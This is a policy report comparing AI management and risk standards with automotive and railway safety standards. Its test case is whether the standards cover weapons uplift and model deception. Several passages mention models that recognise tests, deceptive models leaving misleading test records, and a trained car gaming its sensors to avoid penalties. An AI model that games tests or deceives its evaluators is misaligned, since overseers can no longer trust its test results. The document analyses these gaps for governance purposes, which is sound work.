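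The controls on verification and validation could cover an uplift study or a search for evaluation awareness, but the company decides which measures to use and what counts as passing. A separate annex of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists sources of risk to consider under seven headings: the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology. None of these headings refers to malicious use of a capable model.

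The company must also audit itself at planned intervals, against the standard and its own requirements. The internal auditor checks the effectiveness of the management system, which ISO/IEC defines as the extent to which the organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The auditor should therefore notice if the company skipped an uplift study it had planned, but would have no shortfall to report if the company never planned one. A deceptive model's test records could also pass the audit.

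An outside certification body then examines the management system. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a checklist from one such body, helps companies prepare by having them answer yes or no for each control, but warns that answering yes to all of them does not guarantee certification. An auditor should look beyond the answers for evidence that the company follows its processes, but does not have to repeat the company's model tests.

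| Step | Weapons uplift | Deception by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permitted; required only through law or the company's own commitments | Permitted, but the scope may exclude research models |
| Risk criteria | The company sets the limit | The company sets the limit and the test conditions |
| Risk assessment | Required if it affects the company's AI objectives | The same; "valid" results give an auditor some basis for questions |
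| Impact assessment | Arguably required as foreseeable misuse; no measure | Permitted; no measure |
| Annex A controls | No specific control | No specific control |
| Internal audit | Checks what the company planned | Checks records that the model may have made misleading |
| Certification | Covers the management system, not the amount of uplift | Covers the management system, not the model's honesty |

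### Two companies with the same certificate

Suppose Company A and Company B train equally capable models and sell them to businesses as general assistants. Both describe the intended purpose as answering questions, drafting documents and writing software.

Company A sets an objective that its models should not give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. It decides that raising a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over internet access alone would be unacceptable. Its staff enter uplift in the risk register and run a trial. They find an increase of that size, add a filter and test again before management approves the release.

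Company B's objectives are accuracy, privacy and fair treatment of users. Its staff assess wrong answers, leaks of personal data and discriminatory output with equal care. Under foreseeable misuse, they consider students who cheat and fraudsters who write convincing emails, but nobody mentions weapons.

An auditor could certify both companies. Company B has a documented scope, risk criteria, a repeatable assessment, an impact assessment that covers misuse, justified controls and management approval. Its weak point is the requirement on foreseeable misuse. An auditor would have stronger grounds to object now than in 2023, when ISO/IEC published the standard, because large developers have since published policies on weapons risks and Company B would find it hard to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

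Even if the auditor's objection succeeded, Company B could add weapons to its register, rate the likelihood as low because its customers are businesses, and have its management accept the risk. No clause requires it to run a trial. By the earlier calculation, Company A needs about 1,540 participants to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Company A therefore bears the cost and delay of a large experiment, but a customer who compares the two certificates sees no difference between them.

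The companies could differ in the same way when testing for deception. Company A might investigate how often its model recognises tests and discount those results, while Company B counts every passed test as evidence of good behaviour. Both would have a documented testing method, and the auditor could challenge Company B's method only under the general requirement for valid results.

### Guidance on AI risk

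Both companies could turn to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), for more detailed advice. AI Standards Hub, a British information service, says it follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific guidance where applicable. It is as broad as ISO 31000, so a company can use it to consider either hazard. It is guidance, so a company can ignore its advice without breaking a requirement.

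Some of that advice would probably have led Company B to consider weapons risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) says that organisations following ISO/IEC 23894 should review public information on comparable systems in the market. A developer who did so would soon find competitors that test for weapons uplift. According to a 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, the guidance also recommends using incident reports and interviews with outside experts to identify possible events. It recommends checking whether controls work and how they might fail, which is relevant to filters on dangerous requests. However, each organisation still sets its own risk criteria.

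The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary alternative, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which groups activities under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In a table that matches the framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST pairs a provision on choosing the level of risk management "based on the organization's risk tolerance" with the draft's clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. The NIST framework goes further by advising organisations to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently, though the organisation decides when a risk has reached that point.

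NIST's 2024 generative AI profile applies its AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names twelve risks, including easier access to information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that worked through the profile would therefore be unlikely to overlook uplift, the help a model gives someone trying to build such a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues also credit the profile with drawing attention to misuse, abuse and unsafe repurposing, and with emphasising evaluations of the model or system. The profile does not list deception by the model itself among the twelve risks. It is voluntary and sets no level of uplift at which a developer must withhold a model.

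### Functional safety and AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is narrower. It defines harm as Guide 51 does, so injuries from a weapon would count. But the report is about safety functions, and a model that can explain a toxin is not a safety function.

The ISO/IEC report describes three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: make the design inherently safe, add protective devices, and inform users. It provides methods for AI only in the second step. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that the model never acquires the ability, would resemble inherently safe design, but the report has no method for doing this. It offers more help to a developer who places a filter in front of a capable model, including material on malicious inputs and on supervising an AI component with simpler constraints.

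The report also gives several reasons why AI is difficult to test. Developers may have no complete specification to test against, test coverage is limited, and the system's behaviour may be unpredictable or drift over time. The report has no heading for evaluation awareness.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC is developing a multi-part successor, the technical specification TS 22440. Its draft *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples of application. Even a finished specification would mainly help engineers who use AI in protective functions. It could help a developer strengthen a filter without helping the developer assess how dangerous the unfiltered model is.

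### The first harmonised standard for the AI Act

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October, after the European Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard can therefore claim a presumption of compliance with the matching part of the Act, chiefly Article 17 on quality management.

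EN 18286 ties quality to the law more firmly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. In the October 2025 draft, quality means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to the provider. The draft explicitly requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company cannot leave safety out just because its own objectives do not mention it. The draft also has clauses on monitoring after sale and on reporting serious incidents, and an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

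However, EN 18286 is mainly for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model must manage the tool's risks under the standard, including unfair treatment of applicants. It would have little reason to study whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Selling access only to the model does not make a developer a provider of a high-risk system. The standard creates no general duty for that developer to assess uplift or deception, and separate rules and a code of practice apply to its model.

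### Gaps identified by experts

In April 2024, China's national standards body, SAC, proposed a new ISO/IEC document on generative AI. The proposal form, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), says that access to CBRN knowledge and malware could let malicious users cause harm without specialist training. SAC thought that ISO/IEC 23894 lacked objectives and risk sources for generative AI and did not analyse consequences and likelihood in enough detail. It also thought that ISO/IEC 42001 lacked controls for generative AI risks and that no ISO standard identified who was responsible for addressing them.

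The proposers had an incentive to find gaps, because ISO warns on the form that it may reject proposals without adequate justification, but their account of ISO/IEC 42001 matches the standard's wording. Their technical specification, planned for January 2027, is one of several documents in preparation that deal more directly with general-purpose or generative AI. It would provide guidance, so it could alert a company to the hazard of uplift but not require the company to act. The proposal mentions convincing content and the manipulation of users who rely too much on AI, but not a model that deceives its testers.

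In a broader 2025 study, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. These frameworks are the companies' published policies on severe risks. The comparison covered six areas, from the organisation of risk management to risk treatment. Ziosi and colleagues left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system. The comparison was qualitative, without scores, and it relied on published policies, so it could miss steps the companies took internally.

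The researchers credit the standards with strengths that the company frameworks often lack. The standards make top management responsible for risk and call for adequate resources. They promote a comprehensive search for risks, attention to the limits of knowledge, and several methods of analysis where uncertainty is high. They also connect the analysis to the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas the company frameworks commonly use capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger safeguards) without explaining what probability of harm each threshold represents. Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk both before and after safeguards, but only some of the companies distinguish between the two.

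The frameworks are stronger on particular hazards. They usually name CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, while the risk standards leave companies to identify such hazards themselves. Some frameworks call for deeper tests when a model shows early signs of dangerous ability, which the researchers rarely found in the standards. They also found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover incident reporting and say little about the kind of outside testing that some developers promise.

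Company frameworks can also miss hazards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covered risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability requirement keeps attention on hazards the company can test for. If applied strictly, it could exclude deception in cases where the model hides it best. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' systematic methods with the frameworks' specific hazards and triggers, but a company that did this would still need a reliable test for deception.

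In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unresolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and a failure to apply methods that experts already agree on. The review covers the process of managing risk and does not start from a fixed list of hazards. Neither it nor the 2025 comparison counts how many hazards the standards do not cover.

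The review helps explain why established methods can miss uplift. In HAZOP, a technique for studying industrial processes, engineers use words such as "no", "more" and "less" to look for deviations from the design. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a system into parts and examines how each could fail. A correct answer given to a dangerous person is neither a deviation nor a failed part. A structured "what if" exercise could uncover it, but only if a participant thinks to ask about weapons.

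Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. A shifting baseline can hide how uplift accumulates. If each of five successive models adds one percentage point to a novice's chance of success, every release may look acceptable compared with the last, even though a novice using the fifth model has a chance five points higher than a novice using none. None of the general standards prescribes a common baseline that would prevent this.

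A standards committee could close some of these gaps more easily than others. The review lists ten problems in the planning stage, where organisations set their scope, objectives and criteria. It attributes five to a poor fit with established methods, five to failures of application, and none to a lack of scientific consensus. The researchers caution that a short list of problems may mean only that an area is poorly understood, so the counts do not rank the stages. But a committee could address some of the planning problems through the wording of a standard, for instance by requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to consider weapons misuse.

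Measurement is harder for a standards committee to fix. Ziosi and colleagues list three problems with developers' internal testing, two of which reflect a lack of scientific consensus. Researchers have not agreed on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, or on how to infer real-world effects from the results. A committee could require tests for uplift and deception now, but it would have no agreed method to specify for either.

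## How the car industry adapted the generic safety standard

The car industry has already had to extend a generic safety standard to hazards it didn't cover. ISO's committees first adapted IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, to mass-produced vehicles. Their version covered malfunctioning electronics, but a car can also kill someone when its sensors and software work as designed but misread the road. ISO later wrote further standards for such cases, which resemble uplift in that harm can occur without a malfunction.

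### Why carmakers needed their own version

IEC 61508 suits an installation such as a chemical plant, where engineers add a protective system to one particular site, check it there and hand it over to trained staff. A carmaker builds hundreds of thousands of copies of a design and sells them to the public, so it has to validate the design before production starts and then make sure the factory reproduces it. In a modern car, the protective system is also harder to separate from the machine, because a failure in the electronics that control the brakes in ordinary driving could itself cause a crash.

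ISO published ISO 26262, the automotive version of the generic standard, in November 2011. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011) covers the hazard analysis, and other parts cover hardware, software and supporting processes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* covers production, servicing and scrapping. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, and the second, in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Work on a third edition began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for that edition, had a ballot date in October 2026.

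Carmakers buy most of their electronics from suppliers, who may buy chips and software from others. ISO 26262 requires customer and supplier to agree in writing on who carries out each safety activity. It also lets a supplier develop a part, such as a brake controller, before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check that they hold.

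### Rating a hazard

ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. They play much the same role as the SILs in IEC 61508, but engineers assign them by rating each hazardous event on three scales rather than by starting from a tolerable accident rate.

Severity ranges from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. E4 means more than about 10% of driving time. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of them would normally avoid it, and at C3, fewer than 90% would.

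When all three ratings are above zero, the standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose an electronic fault applies the brakes fully on a motorway. A car close behind could hit the braking car hard enough to kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in fast traffic, so the exposure is E4. Many drivers close behind could not stop in time, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which means the carmaker must develop the braking software to ASIL D. The table compares this event with others. Its ratings are illustrative, and another engineer might dispute them.

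| Event on a motorway | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, with traffic close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Light braking for less than a second | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | None |
| Slow drift out of the lane, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Slow drift out of the lane, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

A carmaker can use the ratings to improve a design. If a simple, independent circuit limits how hard and how long a driver-assistance system can brake, a fault in that system becomes less dangerous, and the system's software may need less rigorous development.

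The last two rows show how much controllability depends on a human driver. The drifting car is rated C1 only because someone is holding the wheel and will steer it back. Without a driver, the same fault is rated two levels higher. Engineers can still analyze a driverless car this way, but they can no longer count on a driver to correct many of its errors.

### Hazards without a malfunction

The first edition of ISO 26262 counted something as a hazard only if the harm would come from "malfunctioning behaviour" of the vehicle's electronics. A later standard (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a car that brakes on the motorway because its software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The driver behind faces the same danger as if a malfunction had caused the braking. But the camera and the computer are working as their designers intended, so the event falls outside ISO 26262, which assumes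 that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it.

As early as 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in a paper on driver-assistance systems that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification for each component, but that this may be impossible for functions that perceive the surroundings (cited in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). For example, nobody can list every condition that makes a shape in a camera image a pedestrian.

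ISO responded with a separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, known as SOTIF. It published a preliminary version in January 2019, and national standards bodies began voting on a full draft in 2021. The finished standard, ISO 21448, came out in June 2022. It uses ISO 26262's definition of hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. A weakness does no harm until a particular condition on the road triggers it, so engineers search for weaknesses and triggering conditions together, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known.

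| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm that the car copes | Change the design, restrict the function or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | Nothing to do | Search through long test drives and simulation, and watch for incidents after sale |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. Developers can work through the known scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, they have to estimate how much risk is left, which again means drawing statistical conclusions from tests without failures. ISO suggests that a carmaker could derive a criterion from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X kilometres, but does not specify X. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles of driving. A carmaker that chose this as its limit would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars met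 it, and might have to start again after a major software change.

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to look for hazards that involve no fault, which ISO 26262 did not, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car, but excludes use of the system "with the intention to cause harm". Another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. Deliberately driving a working car into a crowd exploits no such vulnerability, so neither standard covers it. This is the closest driving equivalent to using a working AI model to build a weapon.

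### Machine learning and the standard's techniques

Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 relies on good development techniques to keep software faults rare. Two studies from the University of Waterloo examined how many of these techniques engineers could still use on a component that learns its behaviour from data.

In the 2017 study, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262. They took the 34 that apply to individual software units rather than the overall architecture, and rated whether engineers could use each one unchanged, would have to adapt it, or could not use it at all. Testing boundary values works on any component, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adapting because a neural network has no readable logic. A rule against reusing variable names has no equivalent in a trained model.

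About 40% of the 34 techniques did not carry over. The highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, where safety depends on them least. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a count of techniques does not measure how much each one contributes to safety.

The 40% figure also rests on the favourable assumption that engineers use machine learning only inside separate components and connect them with ordinary code. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such components to examine, and its internal structure can change whenever engineers retrain it. The researchers advised ISO not to encourage such designs in cars, and a large language model has much the same structure.

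Salay and colleagues also described a hazard that resembles deception. A car that loses points in training for driving too close to others might learn to exploit weaknesses in its sensors, so that it no longer registers how close it is. The researchers thought ISO 26262 could handle this, because engineers can trace the behaviour to a fault in how they set up the reward. That is reasonable once someone has noticed the behaviour, but the sensor data would make the car appear to be keeping its distance.

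The follow-up study looked at why the techniques fail. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, this time counted 83 methods and considered two obstacles: the lack of a complete specification, and a component whose workings people cannot interpret. For each ASIL, they calculated a weighted share of methods that remain usable:

score = (total weight of usable methods) / (total weight of all methods)

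A highly recommended method has a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1. A group with two highly recommended methods and one recommended method therefore has a total weight of 5. If only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the group scores 2/5, or 0.4. The researchers then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

When a component could be interpreted but had no specification, verification methods, such as inspecting the code, scored 0.50 and testing scored 0.52. When it had a specification but nobody could interpret it, verification fell to 0.26 while testing stayed at 0.97. Most language models lack a specification and cannot be interpreted, a combination the researchers did not score. Any method that works in that case must also work when only one of the two problems is present, so verification could score at most 0.26 and testing at most 0.52. Testing would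 then have to provide most of the evidence, and that evidence is weak if a model can recognise tests.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed ways to recover some of what is lost. They recommended that engineers use machine learning only for functions they cannot specify completely, and that they still specify whatever part they can, for example by stating that nothing over eight feet tall is a pedestrian. Engineers can also choose a broader requirement that is easier to specify, such as avoiding all obstacles instead of recognising pedestrians. A language model's developer could similarly write a partial specification that forbids the model from giving instructions for making named toxins.

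### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL, a US organisation that tests and certifies products, took a different approach for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It worked with Edge Case Research on UL 4600, a standard built around a safety case. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the standard as it neared approval. The safety case would cover risk analysis, the design process and the validation of the automated driving system. UL published the standard in April 2020, with long lists of topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, though the developer's arguments can still be weak.

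*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses machine learning directly. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from errors or inadequate outputs of AI components. The specification has chapters on safety arguments, training and test data, safety requirements for machine learning, and monitoring on the road, with a section on validating and approving a system again after retraining. It keeps to the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning and does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

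| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | First edition of ISO 26262 |
| 2012 | Spanfelner and colleagues describe the problem with perception |
| 2017 | First Waterloo study of machine learning |
| March 2018 | Fatal crash in Tempe |
| January 2019 | Preliminary version of ISO 21448 |
| April 2020 | UL 4600 |
| June 2022 | ISO 21448, extended to all levels of driving automation |
| December 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 |

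A preliminary standard came about seven years after the 2012 paper, and a full one after ten. The specification on AI came seven years after the first Waterloo study, and by February 2026 ISO had already marked it for revision. During those years, an established industry with well-staffed committees and decades of crash data was working on a single type of product.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

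The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

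The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. After that second, the braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and in that situation the design called only for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

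The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, so an analysis limited to malfunctions would have found little. None of the car standards applied to the vehicle. ISO 26262 is for series-production vehicles, and the first version of ISO 21448 came out ten months later. Guidelines from SAE International, an engineering association, had covered operator training and oversight in test cars since 2015, but they set no performance criteria.

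If Uber had followed ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 anyway, an assessor would have found several of the problems. The division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, both of which ISO 26262 requires. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, a change that engineers following the standard would have had to analyse. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

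Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazardous scenario. Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. ISO 21448 would have required the designers to deal with the scenario too. The standard also treats an inattentive driver as foreseeable misuse, but Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash.

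Other problems would probably have remained after an assessment. Nobody seems to have foreseen that a person pushing a bicycle would make the system's classification of her switch back and forth, erasing her path each time. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove 560,000 miles, which could rule out, with 95% confidence, only fatal crash rates above about one per 190,000 miles. The rate for human drivers is about 500 times lower than that. The one-second delay was a trade-off between false alarms and late braking, and neither standard specifies how long a delay is acceptable.

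Written procedures would not have guaranteed an attentive operator either. Uber already banned operators from using phones while driving and had cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

Performance standards did not help because none covered emergency braking or automated driving. The Volvo met every federal safety standard that applied to it, and Uber's modifications broke none. The federal government invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. By late 2019, 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California.

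Once Uber accepted the hazard as a design problem after the crash, its engineers could solve it within months. They changed the software to allow for pedestrians anywhere on the road and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

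### What carries over to general-purpose models

ISO 21448 shows that a standards committee can write a safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. A committee for general-purpose models could count harm from correct answers as a hazard, and could list the hazards that every developer must address, as UL 4600 does. It could also adapt the car industry's rules for suppliers. A model's developer would state the conditions under which it had found the model safe, and a company building a product on the model would check that those conditions held.

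The car standards depend on each automated car having an operational design domain, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A general-purpose model has no such domain. Uber's test cars in Tempe could drive themselves only on mapped routes, and the company limited them to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow. Limits like these let engineers list scenarios, estimate how often each occurs and compare the car with human drivers on the same roads. ISO gives a fully automated car an unlimited domain, but the car's task is still limited to driving.

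A general-purpose model has no single task of that kind, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on it can define a domain for the tool and apply much of the car industry's method. The model's developer can restrict access or block some requests, but has no equivalent of a mapped route.

The three scales for rating hazards also fit weapons uplift badly. The highest severity rating, S3, covers fatal injuries, so an attack that kills thousands gets the same rating as a crash that kills one person. Carmakers can estimate exposure and controllability from traffic records and driving experiments, but a model's developer has no comparable data on attacks.

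## How railways and medical devices wrote their own standards

Railways and medical device makers also wrote their own safety standards. In both sectors, a company with a risky product usually has to convince someone outside the project that it is safe before it enters service. Rail engineers took their scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, while the medical committees built on a general process for managing risk.

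### Three railway standards and an independent assessor

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes three linked standards for railway signalling. EN 50126 covers the whole system throughout its life. Engineers use it to identify hazards, compare the risks with acceptance criteria and decide what the safety functions must achieve. EN 50128 covers the software that performs those functions. EN 50129 covers the approval of electronic signalling equipment, for which the supplier must produce a safety case.

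*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how these safety cases fit together. A generic product safety case covers a reusable component, such as a computer that stores speed limits. A generic application safety case covers a set of components that work together for one type of use, and a specific application safety case covers a single installation. The product safety case also states the conditions under which the component is safe, so engineers who reuse it can check that they still hold. The latest version of the standard, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), still emphasises hazard logs and independent assessment.

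In November 2023, CENELEC replaced EN 50128 and a companion standard for software on trains with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Like IEC 61508, EN 50716 has tables that rate techniques for each level of software integrity, from Basic Integrity up to SIL 4. CENELEC accepts that nobody can prove that a fairly complex safety program has no faults.

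EN 50716 is much stricter than the general AI standards about who checks the work. The people who design the software must not validate it, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator must not report to the project manager. The supplier can release the software only after the validator authorises it. From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier or the customer must also appoint an independent assessor, who may work for either company but in a separate part of it from the project team. The assessor can read all the project's documents, watch tests, request more tests and judge whether the software is fit for its purpose, whereas an auditor of an AI management system does not have to form an opinion of the product.

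The assessor still depends on a list of hazards that other people drew up. CENELEC requires the system's documents to define the hazards to be controlled, and the integrity level is chosen in the analysis of the whole system. If that analysis misses a hazard, the software standard has no separate step for finding it.

### What "not recommended" means for AI

The software part of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence in its table of design techniques. Milburn and Erskine (2019), in a paper on rail safety, report that IEC makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "positively not recommended" at higher levels. The entry's full title covers only AI for correcting faults in a running system. EN 50128 had a similar entry, which CENELEC widened in EN 50716 to artificial intelligence and machine learning in general.

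| Standard | Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | AI for fault correction | Level does not exist | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 (2011) | AI for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023) | AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

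A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" but must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan, and the assessor then decides whether to accept them. If the developer instead uses a combination of techniques that CENELEC has approved in advance, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developer applied it correctly. Because AI is rated "not recommended", developers must justify using it case by case. The same rating applies to backward recovery, in which a program returns to an earlier saved state after a fault.

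That argument would be hard to make now. CENELEC lists four problems that it is not confident existing techniques, or those in development, can solve. The training data may omit situations that occur on the railway. Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests cover. It is hard to check that the software has learned the right function. Small changes to an image can completely change how the software classifies it. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) also calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications.

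CENELEC's draft amendment of April 2026, *Railway Applications*, keeps the rating because standards for verifying machine learning are still at an early stage. It adds guidance on generative AI and clarifies that the table does not apply directly to tools that help engineers write software. A supplier could therefore use a language model to draft signalling code. EN 50716 generally places code generators in the strictest class of tools, for which the supplier needs evidence that the output meets its specification or that other checks detect the errors.

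CENELEC separates project roles partly so that different people do not make the same mistake. A supplier that used one model to write both the code and the tests could satisfy the staffing rules but lose some of this protection.

The four problems all concern AI that does a railway job badly. The table has no entry for uplift, because signalling software cannot help someone build a weapon.

### The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

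The Cambrian lines in Wales have run without traditional lineside signals since 2011. A control centre radios each train permission to proceed and a speed limit, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions on the coast gave people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

European technical documents had already identified the main hazard as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance. They set its maximum rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour per train, which corresponds to SIL 4. For 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, that is one occurrence in a century.

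Late on 19 October, the computer that sends speed limits to the trains restarted automatically. It did this 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. The computer kept temporary speed restrictions in volatile memory, so the restart erased them. A second system, called GEST, should have sent them again, but part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

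Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had designed GEST only to SIL 2, so reaching the required level of safety depended on a human check. After each restart, a signaller had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list before letting trains run. But the software that had failed was also responsible for updating the screen. The screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags indicating that they were in force, so the signallers found nothing wrong.

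Four trains ran the next morning without the speed restrictions. The driver of the fourth reported a fault after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. No accident resulted. RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupted, because staff had deleted data and overwritten logs while restoring the service.

Ansaldo STS's hazard log included a failure to apply or display the correct restrictions, but the later steps missed how this could happen. The human check was useful only if the data on the screen took a separate path from the data sent to the trains, and nobody wrote that requirement down. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements for a team in Spain, which probably did not know that separate paths were necessary. The hazard analysis did not reveal that displaying the restrictions and sending them to the trains depended on the same software, and RAIB could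 not establish why. The test that should have confirmed that the screen was correct had no step that checked it.

Ansaldo STS also had no generic product safety case for GEST. It relied on documents from a French high-speed line, where the system was still in development. Engineers on that line later moved the restrictions into permanent memory to avoid an awkward procedure after restarts, which also removed the weakness that remained in Wales.

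The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It closed the objection after Ansaldo STS sent it a review by SNCF, the French railway company. Network Rail, which owns the line, also had a duty to review the requirements, but RAIB concluded that it probably lacked the experience to do this rigorously. Network Rail had not asked the assessor or its own expert groups to examine GEST's requirements critically. Another body assessed the signalling against European specifications, but it did not have to examine GEST in detail.

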